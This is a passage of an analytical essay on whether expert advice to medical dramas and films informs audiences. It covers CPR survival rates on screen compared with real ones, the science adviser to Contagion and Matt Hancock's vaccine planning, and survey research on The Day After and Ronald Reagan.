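Nearly all of these studies came from people with a stake in the result. The Kaiser Family Foundation helped place the fact in *Grey's Anatomy* and then measured whether viewers had learned it. Hollywood, Health & Society arranged the advice for *90210*, and two of the evaluation's three authors worked there at the time, one as its director. The third worked at the CDC, which had supplied the experts and paid for the evaluation. The CDC and the National Cancer Institute jointly paid for the study of Elgin's diet, and their 5 A Day program had given the writers material.

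Funders have added to the pressure for good results. Holtz reports that Hollywood, Health & Society began systematically logging health content on television in 2003 because the public agencies that paid for the program wanted evidence that it worked. Some legislators considered the project frivolous, and budget cuts later reduced it. A string of disappointing evaluations could put such a program's funding at risk.

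The researchers have reported unwelcome findings. Valente and colleagues found that the *ER* storyline had no effect on attitudes to nutrition. The *90210* team published the figures that show the effect of its first survey, and the *Pitt* team highlighted the result that surprised it. The bias is easier to see in the interpretation. The *Pitt* report's subtitle refers to stories that "move audiences to action", but a single survey of people who chose to watch cannot establish that.

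Which storylines get evaluated may matter more. The impact studies that Hollywood, Health & Society listed in 2019 probably cover only 1 or 2 percent of the storylines it has helped with. Researchers need a storyline prominent enough to have a measurable effect and a funder who cares about its subject. The 2019 list includes two storylines about measles vaccination that still had no funding for a study, one of them more than two years after it aired. The average storyline probably teaches viewers less than those studied.

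Outside researchers would reduce the problem, especially if they chose storylines at random from the program's records and registered their predictions in advance. They would need advance access to scripts, which productions have so far given mostly to people they already trust. Valente's team had to write its first survey before knowing whether "5 A Day" would be in the finished episode, even though the team's colleagues had advised the writers.

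### Storylines with and without advice

None of these evaluations, and none of the studies on Hollywood, Health & Society's 2019 list, compared versions of a storyline written with and without expert advice. The advisers' contribution to a storyline's effects therefore has to be judged case by case.

The case for crediting the advice is strongest for *Grey's Anatomy*. The foundation and the show chose the topic together, and only 15% of viewers knew the fact beforehand. The writers probably would not have thought of it themselves, so almost all of the 46-point gain is likely due to the collaboration. This is good evidence that deliberately placing a message in a show teaches viewers, but weaker evidence that answering writers' questions does, which is most of what advisory programs do.

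The *90210* writers were already developing a storyline about BRCA mutations when they asked for expert help, so more viewers would probably have heard of the gene without that help. The experts may have corrected the risk figures or the order of Silver's medical appointments, but the surveys didn't cover most such details.

In a Lear Center experiment described by Rosenthal and colleagues, people read or saw stories about unequal access to health care that offered different kinds of solution or none. Stories in which the whole system changed increased support for fairer policies the most. Stories in which one person solved the problem, such as a heroic doctor who breaks the rules for a patient, left people less supportive of changing the system than stories with no solution did. An adviser who knew this could suggest a different ending. But the experiment measured support for a policy, so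 it can't show whether a more accurate story would leave viewers better informed.

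## How medical dramas distort viewers' sense of the odds

A drama can show a medical procedure correctly every time and still mislead viewers about how often it works, because its writers choose which patients to follow and which of them live. Researchers have examined this most closely for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped. Rescuers press on the chest to keep blood moving, and may also give breaths, drugs and electric shocks. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% of patients survive if their heart stops outside a hospital and about 25% if it stops inside one.

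Even true stories can give the wrong impression. The American series *Rescue 911* re-enacted real emergencies, but it set out to show successful rescues. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television* (Diem, Lantos and Tulsky, 1996) examined 50 consecutive episodes, in which 18 people received CPR and all 18 survived.

### Survival rates on screen

Diem and colleagues also watched the 1994–1995 seasons of two hospital dramas, *ER* and *Chicago Hope*. Their best-known finding, that 67% of the patients who received CPR on the three programs survived to leave the hospital, depends partly on an assumption. *ER* rarely followed patients beyond the emergency department, so the researchers assumed that 18 revived patients whose fate was unknown had all lived. The 67% also includes the 18 survivors from *Rescue 911*. In the two dramas alone, only 4 of 42 patients definitely left the hospital alive,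 although as many as 22 may have.

The paper launched what one of its authors, Lantos, has called "a curious little academic field". The table shows what researchers have counted since. The figures for the older studies come from Kulyk and colleagues and a review by Burgos, Costabel and Alves de Lima (2017), *Perception of success of cardiopulmonary resucitation and the influence of television*. The last column gives the share of all patients who received CPR whose longer-term survival was clear.

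| Series, with year of study | Patients | Revived | Known to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, *Chicago Hope* (1996) | 42 | 67% | 10% |
| Three British dramas (1998) | 32 | 25% | – |
| Four British and American dramas (2009) | 70 | 46% | – |
| *ER* (2014) | 136 | 38% | 5% |
| *Star Trek* (2014) | 96 | 12% | 10% |
| *House*, *Grey's Anatomy* (2015) | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| Three Brazilian series (2025) | 59 | 54% | 44% |
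| Four Chinese dramas (2026) | 39 | 51% | 18% |
| *The Pitt* (2026) | 16 | 56% | 38% |
| **Real patients, US hospitals** | 235,560 | 71% | 22% |
| **Real patients, outside hospital, Europe** | 25,171 | 33% | 8% |

The share of patients revived on screen ranges from 12% to 70%, with no clear trend. None of these series revived patients more often than real American hospitals do. InSight+ (2013), an Australian medical news site, also describes a study in which the immediate success rate on television was close to the real one. Survival rates may be higher in films. In 35 film scenes from 2003 to 2012 in which someone used a defibrillator, 88% of patients in hospital survived, as did 67% of those elsewhere.

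Television differs from reality more clearly in what happens after a patient regains a pulse. Many real patients die days later or survive with brain damage. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* (Padrao, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) found that 43% of patients whose hearts stopped in hospital survived in the Brazilian series, compared with 17% in real Brazilian hospitals. Of the 26 survivors on screen, 25 had good brain function afterwards, compared with about two thirds of survivors in the American hospital figures. The comparison with Brazilian hospitals is slightly unfair, because the researchers judged survival at the end of the episode, and some of those patients might have died later.

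Researchers sometimes overstate the gap between survival on television and in real life. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) examined *Chicago Med*, *Code Black* and *Grey's Anatomy*. Of the characters whose hearts stopped because of illness, 32% made a good recovery, which the paper describes as 4.6 times the real rate of 6.9%. But that real rate covers only people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital, while many of the characters were already in one. Among real patients whose hearts stop in American hospitals, about 15% make a good recovery, so the characters did roughly twice as well.

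*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) reports a long-term survival rate of 35% among the 20 patients who were alive after CPR, and concludes that the dramas were too optimistic. Of all 39 patients, however, 7 (18%) definitely survived long term, which is within the 9.1% to 20.1% range the paper gives for real Chinese hospitals. The fates of another 8 are unknown, so the true figure could be as high as 38%.

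There is good evidence that recent American and Brazilian hospital dramas exaggerate how many patients recover. The evidence is weaker for the Chinese dramas and *ER*, and the British series of the 1990s and *Star Trek* do not fit the pattern.

### How every scene can be right and the total wrong

Writers raise the survival rate partly by choosing unusual patients. A 23-year-old gunshot victim makes a more dramatic story than an 85-year-old with heart failure. In the programs that Diem and colleagues watched, 65% of the people who received CPR were children, teenagers or young adults. Only 28% had a problem that began in the heart, whereas heart disease causes 75% to 95% of real cardiac arrests. Bitter and colleagues counted only 6 people aged 65 or over among 106 patients.

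Survival also depends on heart rhythm. An electric shock can correct some abnormal rhythms but not others, and it can't restart a heart that has flatlined. In a set of 36,902 hospital cases cited by Burgos and colleagues, 18% of all patients survived, including 36% of those with a shockable rhythm and about 11% of those known to have another rhythm. Only 23% of the patients had a shockable rhythm, compared with 9 of the 12 patients in *The Pitt* whose rhythm was clear.

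Suppose a drama gave three quarters of its patients a shockable rhythm, and then let patients with each rhythm survive exactly as often as they do in real hospitals:

survival on screen = 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 11% ≈ 30%

A doctor could check every scene and find nothing wrong, yet patients would survive almost twice as often as in real life.

*The Pitt* portrays resuscitation realistically but may overstate how often patients survive it. Kulyk and colleagues, a team of intensive care doctors in Hamburg, reviewed its first 30 episodes and praised their realism. The characters checked for a pulse correctly whenever viewers could see the check, put their hands in the right place in 15 of 16 cases and never shocked a heart that had flatlined. Their main fault was the speed of chest compressions, which was right in only 3 of 16 cases. At real survival rates, about 3 of the 16 patients would have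 left the hospital alive, but at least 6 did. With so few patients, chance alone could produce that difference, although on a TV show the writers decide who survives. Experts quoted in MDLinx's *Docs sound off* also complain that the series makes rare emergencies look common.

In the Chinese dramas, the number of patients known to survive was realistic, but characters pressed the chest at the right speed only 28% of the time. They averaged 142 compressions a minute, while guidelines recommend 100 to 120. Shows can evidently get medical details wrong without misrepresenting how often patients survive, or the reverse. In the Brazilian series, patients were no more likely to survive when the characters followed the guidelines closely.

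Medical advisers don't guarantee realistic survival rates. *The Pitt* had expert help throughout its first season, *Grey's Anatomy* has had its own director of medical research, and all four Chinese dramas employed medical consultants. Padrao and colleagues note that medical series usually have such advice. Because almost every series has it, there are few without it for comparison. The advisers may have persuaded writers to drop other unlikely recoveries.

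### What viewers believe

Most people greatly overestimate how often CPR works. Marco and Larkin (2008), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, surveyed 1,831 Americans, who estimated on average that 54% of people survive after their heart stops. In a 2016 survey of 500 patients and companions in a Californian emergency department, at least half put CPR's success rate above 75%, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Is CPR overrated?*. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 90.7% of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over overestimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving after receiving CPR outside a hospital.

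Misjudging the odds of surviving CPR matters most to people who are old or seriously ill and must decide whether they want doctors to attempt it. CPR can break ribs, and survivors may have severe brain damage. Murphy, Burrows and colleagues interviewed 287 patients aged 60 or over at a Denver clinic for *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994). Of these patients, 41% said they would want CPR if their hearts stopped during an acute illness. That fell to 22% after they learned that the chance of survival was 10% to 17%.

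The same optimism that could mislead patients about their odds may still be useful if it encourages bystanders to start CPR. Someone who collapses in the street with no heartbeat will almost certainly die without help, so a passer-by should start CPR whether the chance of success is 10% or 50%. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 93 television episodes in which a character's heart stops outside a hospital. Someone performs CPR in 91.4% of them, whereas in real life fewer than half of the people who collapse in front of witnesses receive it from a bystander.

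### Whether television causes the overestimate

The surveys suggest, but don't establish, that viewers get their optimism from television. About 95% of the people in the Californian survey named it as their main source of information about CPR, and the average American estimate of 54% falls within the range of revival rates on screen. But people who have no idea of a percentage often guess 50%, which was the median answer in Marco and Larkin's survey. And if nearly everyone learns about CPR from television, a survey will include very few people who learned about it elsewhere to serve as a comparison.

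Comparisons between frequent and infrequent viewers are more informative. Bitter and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which high-school students who watched medical dramas overestimated survival after CPR. Zhou and Feng describe similar research in which weekly viewers gave the highest estimates and people who never watched gave the lowest. Cultivation theory predicts this pattern, but selection bias could also produce it, because people who have faith in medicine may enjoy watching doctors save lives.

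Other results fit less well with the idea that television causes this optimism. In a survey about CPR on children, most people overestimated the chances of recovery, but the number of questions they got right was unrelated to how much television they watched. In the Californian survey, optimism was also unrelated to people's experience of healthcare. If television were the main cause, one might expect people who had seen real patients to be more realistic. Another study cited by Bitter and colleagues found that patients with lung disease who watched educational programs gave more accurate estimates than those who relied on medical dramas, newspapers or the internet, so dramas were not the only source associated with less accurate estimates.

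News coverage also favours survivors. In January 2023, millions of Americans saw the football player Damar Hamlin go into cardiac arrest during a game. Medical staff gave him CPR, and he recovered fully (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Someone who has never watched a hospital drama could still overestimate the odds of survival because they remember that rescue or hope for the best.

Viewers claim to be sceptical of medical dramas. In a survey reported by Voice of America, more than 70% of people watched them regularly, but only 12% called them a reliable source of health information. Their scepticism may not protect them, since readers in Green and Brock's experiments absorbed beliefs from a story whether or not it was labelled as fiction.

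Bitter and colleagues conclude that the data linking dramas to misinformed patients are limited. Television probably contributes, because people readily generalise from vivid cases, but the surveys can't show how much. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to watch one of two matching sets of episodes, in which either half or a quarter of the patients survive CPR, and asking them about real survival rates a few weeks later.

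### Checking a season instead of a scene

Advisory programs mostly answer questions about a particular scene or storyline. A writer might ask whether a patient could survive after ten minutes of CPR, and an honest doctor would say yes. If writers asked the same question about 16 patients, they could get an honest yes each time and let all of them live. Each scene would be plausible, but the season as a whole would overstate how often patients survive CPR, and few advisers have any reason to review a whole season.

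Even researchers who criticise the survival rates mostly recommend correcting the technique shown on screen. Kulyk and colleagues suggest small changes to scripts and choreography. Zhou and Feng want consultants on set during important procedures. They propose a disclaimer rather than fewer survivors, because they accept that more deaths could make the stories less engaging. Similar warnings did little good in the experiments on factual errors in stories, although those experiments tested false facts rather than misleading frequencies.

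An adviser could keep a running count of how many patients live and compare it with hospital records. To match real survival rates, *The Pitt* would have had to change the fate of only about three patients in 30 episodes, assuming that the three whose outcome is unclear died. The writers could also keep a hopeful ending and have a doctor mention how unusual it is. *Grey's Anatomy* taught viewers a 98% success rate through dialogue, but its plot was consistent with that figure. Viewers may be less convinced by a doctor who says that most patients die if the patient on screen wakes up soon afterward.

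People can agree fairly easily on whether a patient survived, but agreeing on what counts as a doctor's mistake is much harder. In *The Depiction of Medical Errors in a Sample of Medical Television Shows* (Carney, King and colleagues, 2020), four medical students watched the same episodes of eight series, and their counts ranged from 2.5 to 14.8 errors an hour. An adviser who wanted a season to show a realistic number of mistakes would first have to define a mistake.

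## Epidemic films and the example of Contagion

Most of the consultants Frank interviewed joined films that already had a plot. But before Scott Burns started writing the script for *Contagion* (2011), Steven Soderbergh's thriller about a new virus that spreads around the world, he met experts on infectious disease, according to an article on the film critic Emanuel Levy's website, also called *Contagion*. The experts included two epidemiologists, Larry Brilliant, who had helped the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, and Mark Smolinski, who had trained at the CDC.

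When Burns also asked for the best virologist to help him create a believable virus, people named Ian Lipkin of Columbia University "without hesitation" (Wallis, 2011, *Mailman School Virus Hunter Ian Lipkin Puts Science on Screen in "Contagion"*). Other film-makers had approached Lipkin, but this was the first time he agreed. He became technical adviser in March 2009, two and a half years before the film's release (Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, *Prof. Ian Lipkin Brings Science to Hollywood's Contagion*).

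The Nation's Health reports that Lipkin helped develop the plot, commented on the sets and dialogue, and coached the actors. Before filming, he took Kate Winslet, who plays an epidemic investigator, to the CDC, where several of the main characters work. He also got a finished scene changed. In the film, a scientist skips clinical trials and tests an experimental vaccine by injecting herself. In the first version, she injected it through her stockings, and Lipkin pointed out that no respectable researcher would be so sloppy. According to Scientific American's *Contagion Spreads Truths about Bioterrorism*, the crew reshot the scene with her tights off.

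### Building the virus

Lipkin's team started from Nipah, a virus that jumped from bats to pigs to people in Malaysia in the late 1990s and killed more than 100 people before quarantine contained it. To make the fictional virus, MEV-1, they combined Nipah with a pig virus from the same family. According to *Microbial pathogens in the movies*, they wanted a virus as deadly as Nipah and as contagious as mumps, which is related to the pig virus. In Participant's *The Real Threat of Contagion*, Lipkin says his team built a three-dimensional model of the virus, then worked out how it would spread and evolve and how scientists would discover it.

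This gave the story consistent rules, but it didn't make such a virus likely. When the film came out, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, called it "very plausible". Several other experts thought it unlikely that a new virus could be both so deadly and so contagious, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Both views could be right, because each element can be realistic even when the combination is rare, as with resuscitation in hospital dramas.

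Frieden also had a reason to like the film, since Burns wanted "public health people and science people to be the heroes". Lipkin, whom the production paid, hoped it would warn people about epidemics. The advisers wanted the film to be accurate, but they also wanted it to win support for their field.

### The basic reproduction number

In one scene, Winslet's character stands at a whiteboard and explains the basic reproduction number, or R0, to local health officials. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. She says it is usually about one for seasonal flu and more than three for smallpox.

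Small differences in this number matter because infections multiply. If each case infects R others, one case leads to R × R in the second round of infection and Rⁿ in round n. The number also determines how many people must be immune to stop an epidemic from growing. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only R0 × (1 − p) people on average. That falls below one when

p > 1 − 1/R0

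| R0 | New infections in the tenth round, from one case | Share who must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 14 | 23% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 3 | 59,049 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 75% |

This arithmetic shaped British government policy in 2020. *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock* (Hancock, 2025), by the former health secretary, puts the UK's reproduction number in late March 2020 at between 2 and 3. A survey in April suggested that only 5% of people had had Covid-19. Hancock concluded that, with so few people immune, the country had to suppress the virus until a vaccine arrived.

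The reproduction number, R0, leaves out how quickly people pass the virus on and how much they vary in the number of others they infect. A viewer would need to know both to understand an epidemic. With an R0 of 2, ten rounds of infection take a month if people pass the virus on after three days, and two months if they take six. If one person in ten infects 20 others and the rest infect nobody, the average is still 2, but stopping a few large gatherings could prevent most of the infections.

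### The film compared with Covid-19

*Contagion* anticipated much of what people did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its characters trace the contacts of sick people, hoard supplies and live under quarantine. A blogger played by Jude Law spreads rumours and promotes a worthless plant remedy, forsythia. Covid-19 had its own false cures, including hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. In the film the false cure comes from a man trying to make money, whereas Hancock describes pressure from politicians and newspaper editors to declare treatments effective before the trials had finished. The film correctly showed that people would want to believe in a cure, but more powerful people helped to promote one during Covid-19 than it suggested.

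The film's virus, MEV-1, killed more than 20% of the people it infected, while early estimates for Covid-19 were around 2%, according to Montefiore's *Fact checking Contagion in wake of coronavirus the 2011 movie is trending*. Even 2% was probably too high, because early testing missed many mild cases. A viewer who used the film as a guide might have been too frightened of Covid-19, or might have dismissed it because it was so much milder than MEV-1.

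The film also shows a vaccine reaching the public within a few months. In January 2020, British officials told Hancock that a new vaccine normally took five to ten years, and 12 to 18 months at best if they rushed everything. The first patient received an approved vaccine on 8 December, less than 11 months after the government had decided to pursue one. The film was too optimistic, but it came closer than a fact-checker in 2011 would have had reason to expect. The real vaccines took longer partly because the scientists behind them didn't skip the trials, though they saved time by running stages in parallel and sending results to the regulator as they came in.

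*Contagion* was more misleading about how a virus like Covid-19 spreads. Its virus can travel through the air, but the film focuses on what people touch, which is easier to show. *New ways*, an article on pandemics in science fiction, describes a restaurant scene in which close-ups make stirring a drink or touching a door handle look dangerous. Covid-19 spreads mainly through the air that infected people breathe out, and much less through surfaces. The scene was reasonable for an invented virus, but a viewer who applied it to Covid-19 might have cleaned their shopping and not opened the windows.

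### The contrast with *Outbreak*

*Outbreak* (1995) also had expert help, including from Donna Cline, who talked a producer out of showing a writhing virus. But its plot depends on a secret military weapons program, a general who wants to bomb an infected town, and a treatment that the heroes get from a monkey almost as soon as they capture it. In Sloan Science & Film's *Contagion Revisited By Its Screenwriter and Science Advisor*, Burns said the science in *Outbreak* didn't make sense to him, which was one of his reasons for wanting to write a different kind of epidemic film.

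The two films suggest that advice does more for accuracy when it influences the premise. Cline corrected how the virus looked, whereas Lipkin's team helped decide what the virus was and what would follow from it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early advice, because Burns and Soderbergh wanted a realistic film from the start and would probably have made a more accurate one than *Outbreak* even if their advisers had joined later.

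### What audiences took from the film

The best-documented effect is the pandemic's effect on demand for the film. In early 2020, *Contagion* entered the iTunes top ten, and it became one of the year's ten most rented films, according to *Surfing uncertainty with screams*. *What we may learn* (Doherty and Giordano, 2020) cites a 4,900% rise in internet users' interest in pandemic films. Interest was therefore 50 times its earlier level, but this figure doesn't measure how many people watched the films, and the audience could still have been small if interest started low.

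People who watched during the outbreak were also unusual, because they chose a frightening film about what everyone already feared. *Catharsis Through Cinema*, an Italian interview study, found that some viewers wanted to be better informed but didn't expect to learn anything useful for coping with Covid-19. One woman, Francesca, was intrigued because some moments seemed exactly like what she was living through. She was judging the film by her own experience rather than using it to understand what was happening to her.

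Researchers have also studied whether frightening films prepare people emotionally. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* reports that Scrivner and colleagues (2021) found that people who had seen more horror films reported greater psychological resilience in the early months of the pandemic. Watching horror may let people practise staying calm. But people who are hard to frighten may watch more horror, and they would have coped better anyway. Someone can also stay calm through an epidemic while misunderstanding how the disease spreads.

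None of this evidence shows that viewers of *Contagion* understood epidemics better. To test that, researchers would need to ask viewers, and a comparable group who hadn't seen the film, questions such as how many new cases to expect after ten rounds of infection. They would also need to ask about fatality and vaccines, since viewers could have learned the reproduction number from Winslet's character but picked up false expectations about these other topics from the rest of the film.

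### Matt Hancock and Britain's vaccine orders

Some people credit nuclear war films with moving officials, and *Contagion* may likewise have mattered most through one viewer, Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary. On 3 February 2021, he told LBC Radio that the film had shown him what would happen once a vaccine existed. He said the most stressful moment comes after approval, "when there's a huge row about the order of priority". BBC's *Covid* reports that he had insisted on ordering two doses for every adult and had asked early for clinical advice on who should be vaccinated first. He added that the film was not his "primary" source of advice.

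Hancock probably did talk about the film while planning the vaccine program, rather than inventing the story for the radio. Two days before the LBC interview, Sky News quoted a former health department adviser as saying, "He would keep referring to the end of the film." Iacobucci's *Sixty seconds on . . . Contagion* repeats the remark. That week, *Secrets of the Vaccine Taskforce's success* (Balls, 2021) also described Hancock using the film's ending as a reminder to prepare for a scramble. Balls, a political journalist, relied largely on unnamed ministers and officials, who may have been Hancock's allies.

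It is much harder to show that the film changed the order. Hancock doesn't mention it in his 67-page witness statement to the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, where he gives other reasons for his decisions. A proposed deal between Oxford University and the American drug company Merck would have let Britain only "expect" the first doses of the Oxford vaccine. Hancock feared that the United States would use its laws to claim them, so he rejected the deal and asked Oxford to find another manufacturer. These reasons are enough to explain his decisions without the film. Its absence from his statement doesn't disprove the story, though, because a politician giving evidence about thousands of lives might prefer not to bring up a Hollywood film.

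In the spring of 2020, Britain had also competed with other governments for masks and gloves, and Balls reports that contracts became meaningless. Anyone involved could have learned to secure supplies early without having seen *Contagion*. Other officials also saw the danger. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines*, four of the first five vaccine contracts gave Britain some priority access, in case global demand exceeded supply. One official told Balls that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, was responsible for the Oxford deal, whereas Hancock's statement puts more weight on his own demands.

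The size of the order is the part most likely to have depended on Hancock personally. He says AstraZeneca, which became Oxford's manufacturer, first proposed enough vaccine for 30 million people, and that he insisted on 100 million doses, enough for 50 million. Iacobucci puts the original figure at 30 million doses, which would make the increase 70 million doses instead of 40 million. Some members of the government's Vaccine Taskforce wanted to order only enough for the most vulnerable. Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had argued for covering the whole population.

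The reproduction number is a better reason for a large order than the film's ending. Vaccinating 30 million people would have covered about 45% of the population, too few to stop a virus with an R0 of 2 or 3 even if the vaccine had prevented every infection. Vaccinating 50 million would have covered about 75%, which would have been enough with a perfect vaccine. The real vaccines prevented far fewer infections than a perfect one would have, but nobody knew this in the spring of 2020. Hancock could have reached his conclusion from his own department's figures, and he says he rejected vaccinating only the vulnerable partly because ending the pandemic required reducing transmission.

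The story was also convenient. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, points out that Hancock had expected a vaccine when many of his colleagues doubted one would arrive. Saying so in public would have embarrassed the government, and telling a story about a popular film avoided that. Bush doesn't claim the story was false.

*Contagion* most likely gave Hancock a vivid way to argue for something he already had several reasons to want. That could still have helped him persuade sceptical colleagues. But Britain had secured 407 million doses of various vaccines by February 2021, so a smaller Oxford order might not have left many people unvaccinated in the end.

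If the film influenced Hancock, its advisers may deserve some credit. Lipkin had hoped it would draw attention to the lack of investment in making and distributing vaccines, which is close to the lesson Hancock described. But a fight over a scarce cure is an obvious ending for a thriller, and Burns might have written it without a virologist's help.

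## Nuclear war films and their effects on the public and officials

Hancock's story about *Contagion* resembles older claims that films about nuclear war influenced an American president. One of those films, *The Day After*, drew so many viewers that researchers around the country studied its effect on the public. About 100 million Americans watched the ABC television film on 20 November 1983. No television film had ever had a larger audience, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). In the film, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and ruins the farms around it, and many of the survivors die of radiation sickness.

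The film's science came largely from books and reports. Its writer, Edward Hume, used two US government publications on the effects of nuclear weapons and work by opponents of the arms race such as Physicians for Social Responsibility. The Department of Defense reviews the scripts of films it assists, and it insisted that this one blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the film-makers turned down its help.

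Supporters and opponents both expected the film to change people's minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the growth of nuclear arsenals, organised viewing parties to recruit members. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Doctors cleared their schedules for the day after the broadcast to help distressed viewers, but hotlines stayed mostly quiet. A survey of parents the night after the broadcast, reported in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), found that the film hadn't upset children much overall.

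### What the surveys found

The best-known study, *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984), reports telephone interviews conducted on the night of the broadcast, with 510 people across the country before it and 418 after it. Support for a freeze by both superpowers didn't change, and neither did opposition to unilateral disarmament. Nor did people think nuclear war was more likely than before. With these samples, the margin of error is about 5 or 6 percentage points. The survey therefore rules out a very large shift in opinion, but it could have missed a shift of 3 points, which would be 3 million people in an audience of 100 million.

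Other studies make even a modest shift look unlikely. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research on the film, including more than a dozen papers that measured opinions on nuclear policy. None of those papers found an effect on these opinions, although their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country and people were questioned from minutes to months after the broadcast.

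Adams did find one surprising change. Before the film, 47% of people refused to say whether Reagan or his Democratic rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58% refused, which Adams interprets as a gain for Reagan because fewer people linked him with nuclear war. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

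The White House may have helped to produce this result. In a *Diary Entry* from 18 November, Reagan (1983) called *The Day After* "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by presenting it as a reason to continue his policies. George Shultz, the secretary of state, made that argument on ABC straight after the film. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) describes a wider White House campaign with conservative groups that moved the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing it. Adams's survey can't separate the effect of the film from that of Shultz's interview.

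Surveys that started earlier found larger changes in people's feelings. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and rated their chances of surviving one lower. They also felt less able to help prevent it, yet were more likely to say they intended to do something, especially if they had seen the film.

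Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the weeks of publicity contributed. That would also help explain why Adams, whose first interviews came after most of the publicity, found so little change. But answering the first survey may also have made people think about nuclear war, just as the first survey in the *90210* study made women aware of the BRCA gene.

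A study of students better isolates the film's effect. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and ten days after it, without telling them what the study was about. Only those who had watched the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their views on arms control stayed the same.

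*Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984) reports interviews with 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but they didn't rate nuclear war as more important relative to inflation, unemployment or crime. Viewers also talked about nuclear issues more than non-viewers did, which Miller and Quarles attributed to people who were already discussing the subject choosing to watch. According to Fiske, the extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

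### Why opinion on policy barely moved

Much of the public already agreed with what the film showed. Fiske reports that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze and about 70% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. In survey data cited by Powell, predictions that a nuclear war was imminent had already peaked in 1982, the year before the film. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments suggested that stories change opinions most on subjects people have thought little about, but by 1983 the public had thought about nuclear war more than about most subjects.

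*The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would do, but it left out the political argument over how to prevent one. Nelson and Slem found that students' views on arms control were related to whether they trusted Soviet intentions and whether they thought nuclear superiority mattered, and the film addressed neither question. Two equally horrified viewers could still disagree about whether the country needed fewer missiles or a stronger deterrent.

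Overpeck describes two such families that a television news program found. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, saw the film as a slap in the face to complacent people, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film that supported or undermined its view.

Another possible explanation is that the film frightened people without telling them what to do. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that this would make viewers less willing to act. The evidence is mixed. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents felt more helpless, but more of them planned to act. According to Fiske, some viewers called an antinuclear group's toll-free number, mostly to ask for information.

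Opinions on military spending also changed little after a series with the opposite politics, ABC's *Amerika* (1987), which depicted life under Soviet occupation. The conservative think tank EPPC (1987) reports that before the series, 15% of Adams's respondents thought the United States spent too little on its military, and 15% of viewers thought so afterwards. The share who thought it spent too much fell only from 45% to 42%.

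Advisers should find out which belief people's opinions depend on before choosing what a story should explain. The *Grey's Anatomy* storyline about HIV changed opinions by correcting viewers' idea of the risk to the baby. Learning more about radiation sickness gave people no comparable reason to change their minds about arms control.

### Ronald Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public saw it. In that day's *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Deterrence was already his policy, and he did not write that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy, though retellings sometimes claim he did.

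The case for the film's influence depends on Reagan's later change in approach to the Soviet Union. By early 1984 he was speaking about the country in much more conciliatory terms, and his administration was seeking better relations and arms talks. Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, credits the film as one of several events behind this change. Similarly, the political scientist Beth Fischer argues in a book reviewed by the Hoover Institution that three events in the autumn of 1983 affected Reagan deeply: the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner, *The Day After*, and a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war.

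It is very hard to tell what the film contributed, because so much happened in less than three months. Some possible causes are also older. Reagan had received briefings on nuclear war in 1981, and there was a nuclear war exercise in 1982, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* emphasises the huge antinuclear protests in the United States and Europe. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* objects to Fischer's argument on the grounds that Reagan had already shown some flexibility towards Moscow in spring 1983.

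Reagan's own reason for talking to the Soviets was that they might be frightened. On 18 November, in the same diary entry in which he dismissed the film as propaganda, he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he also weighed intelligence reports of Soviet alarm and wondered whether Soviet leaders were "scared of us & think we are a threat". This concern didn't come from *The Day After*, which is about what happens to people in Kansas and Missouri.

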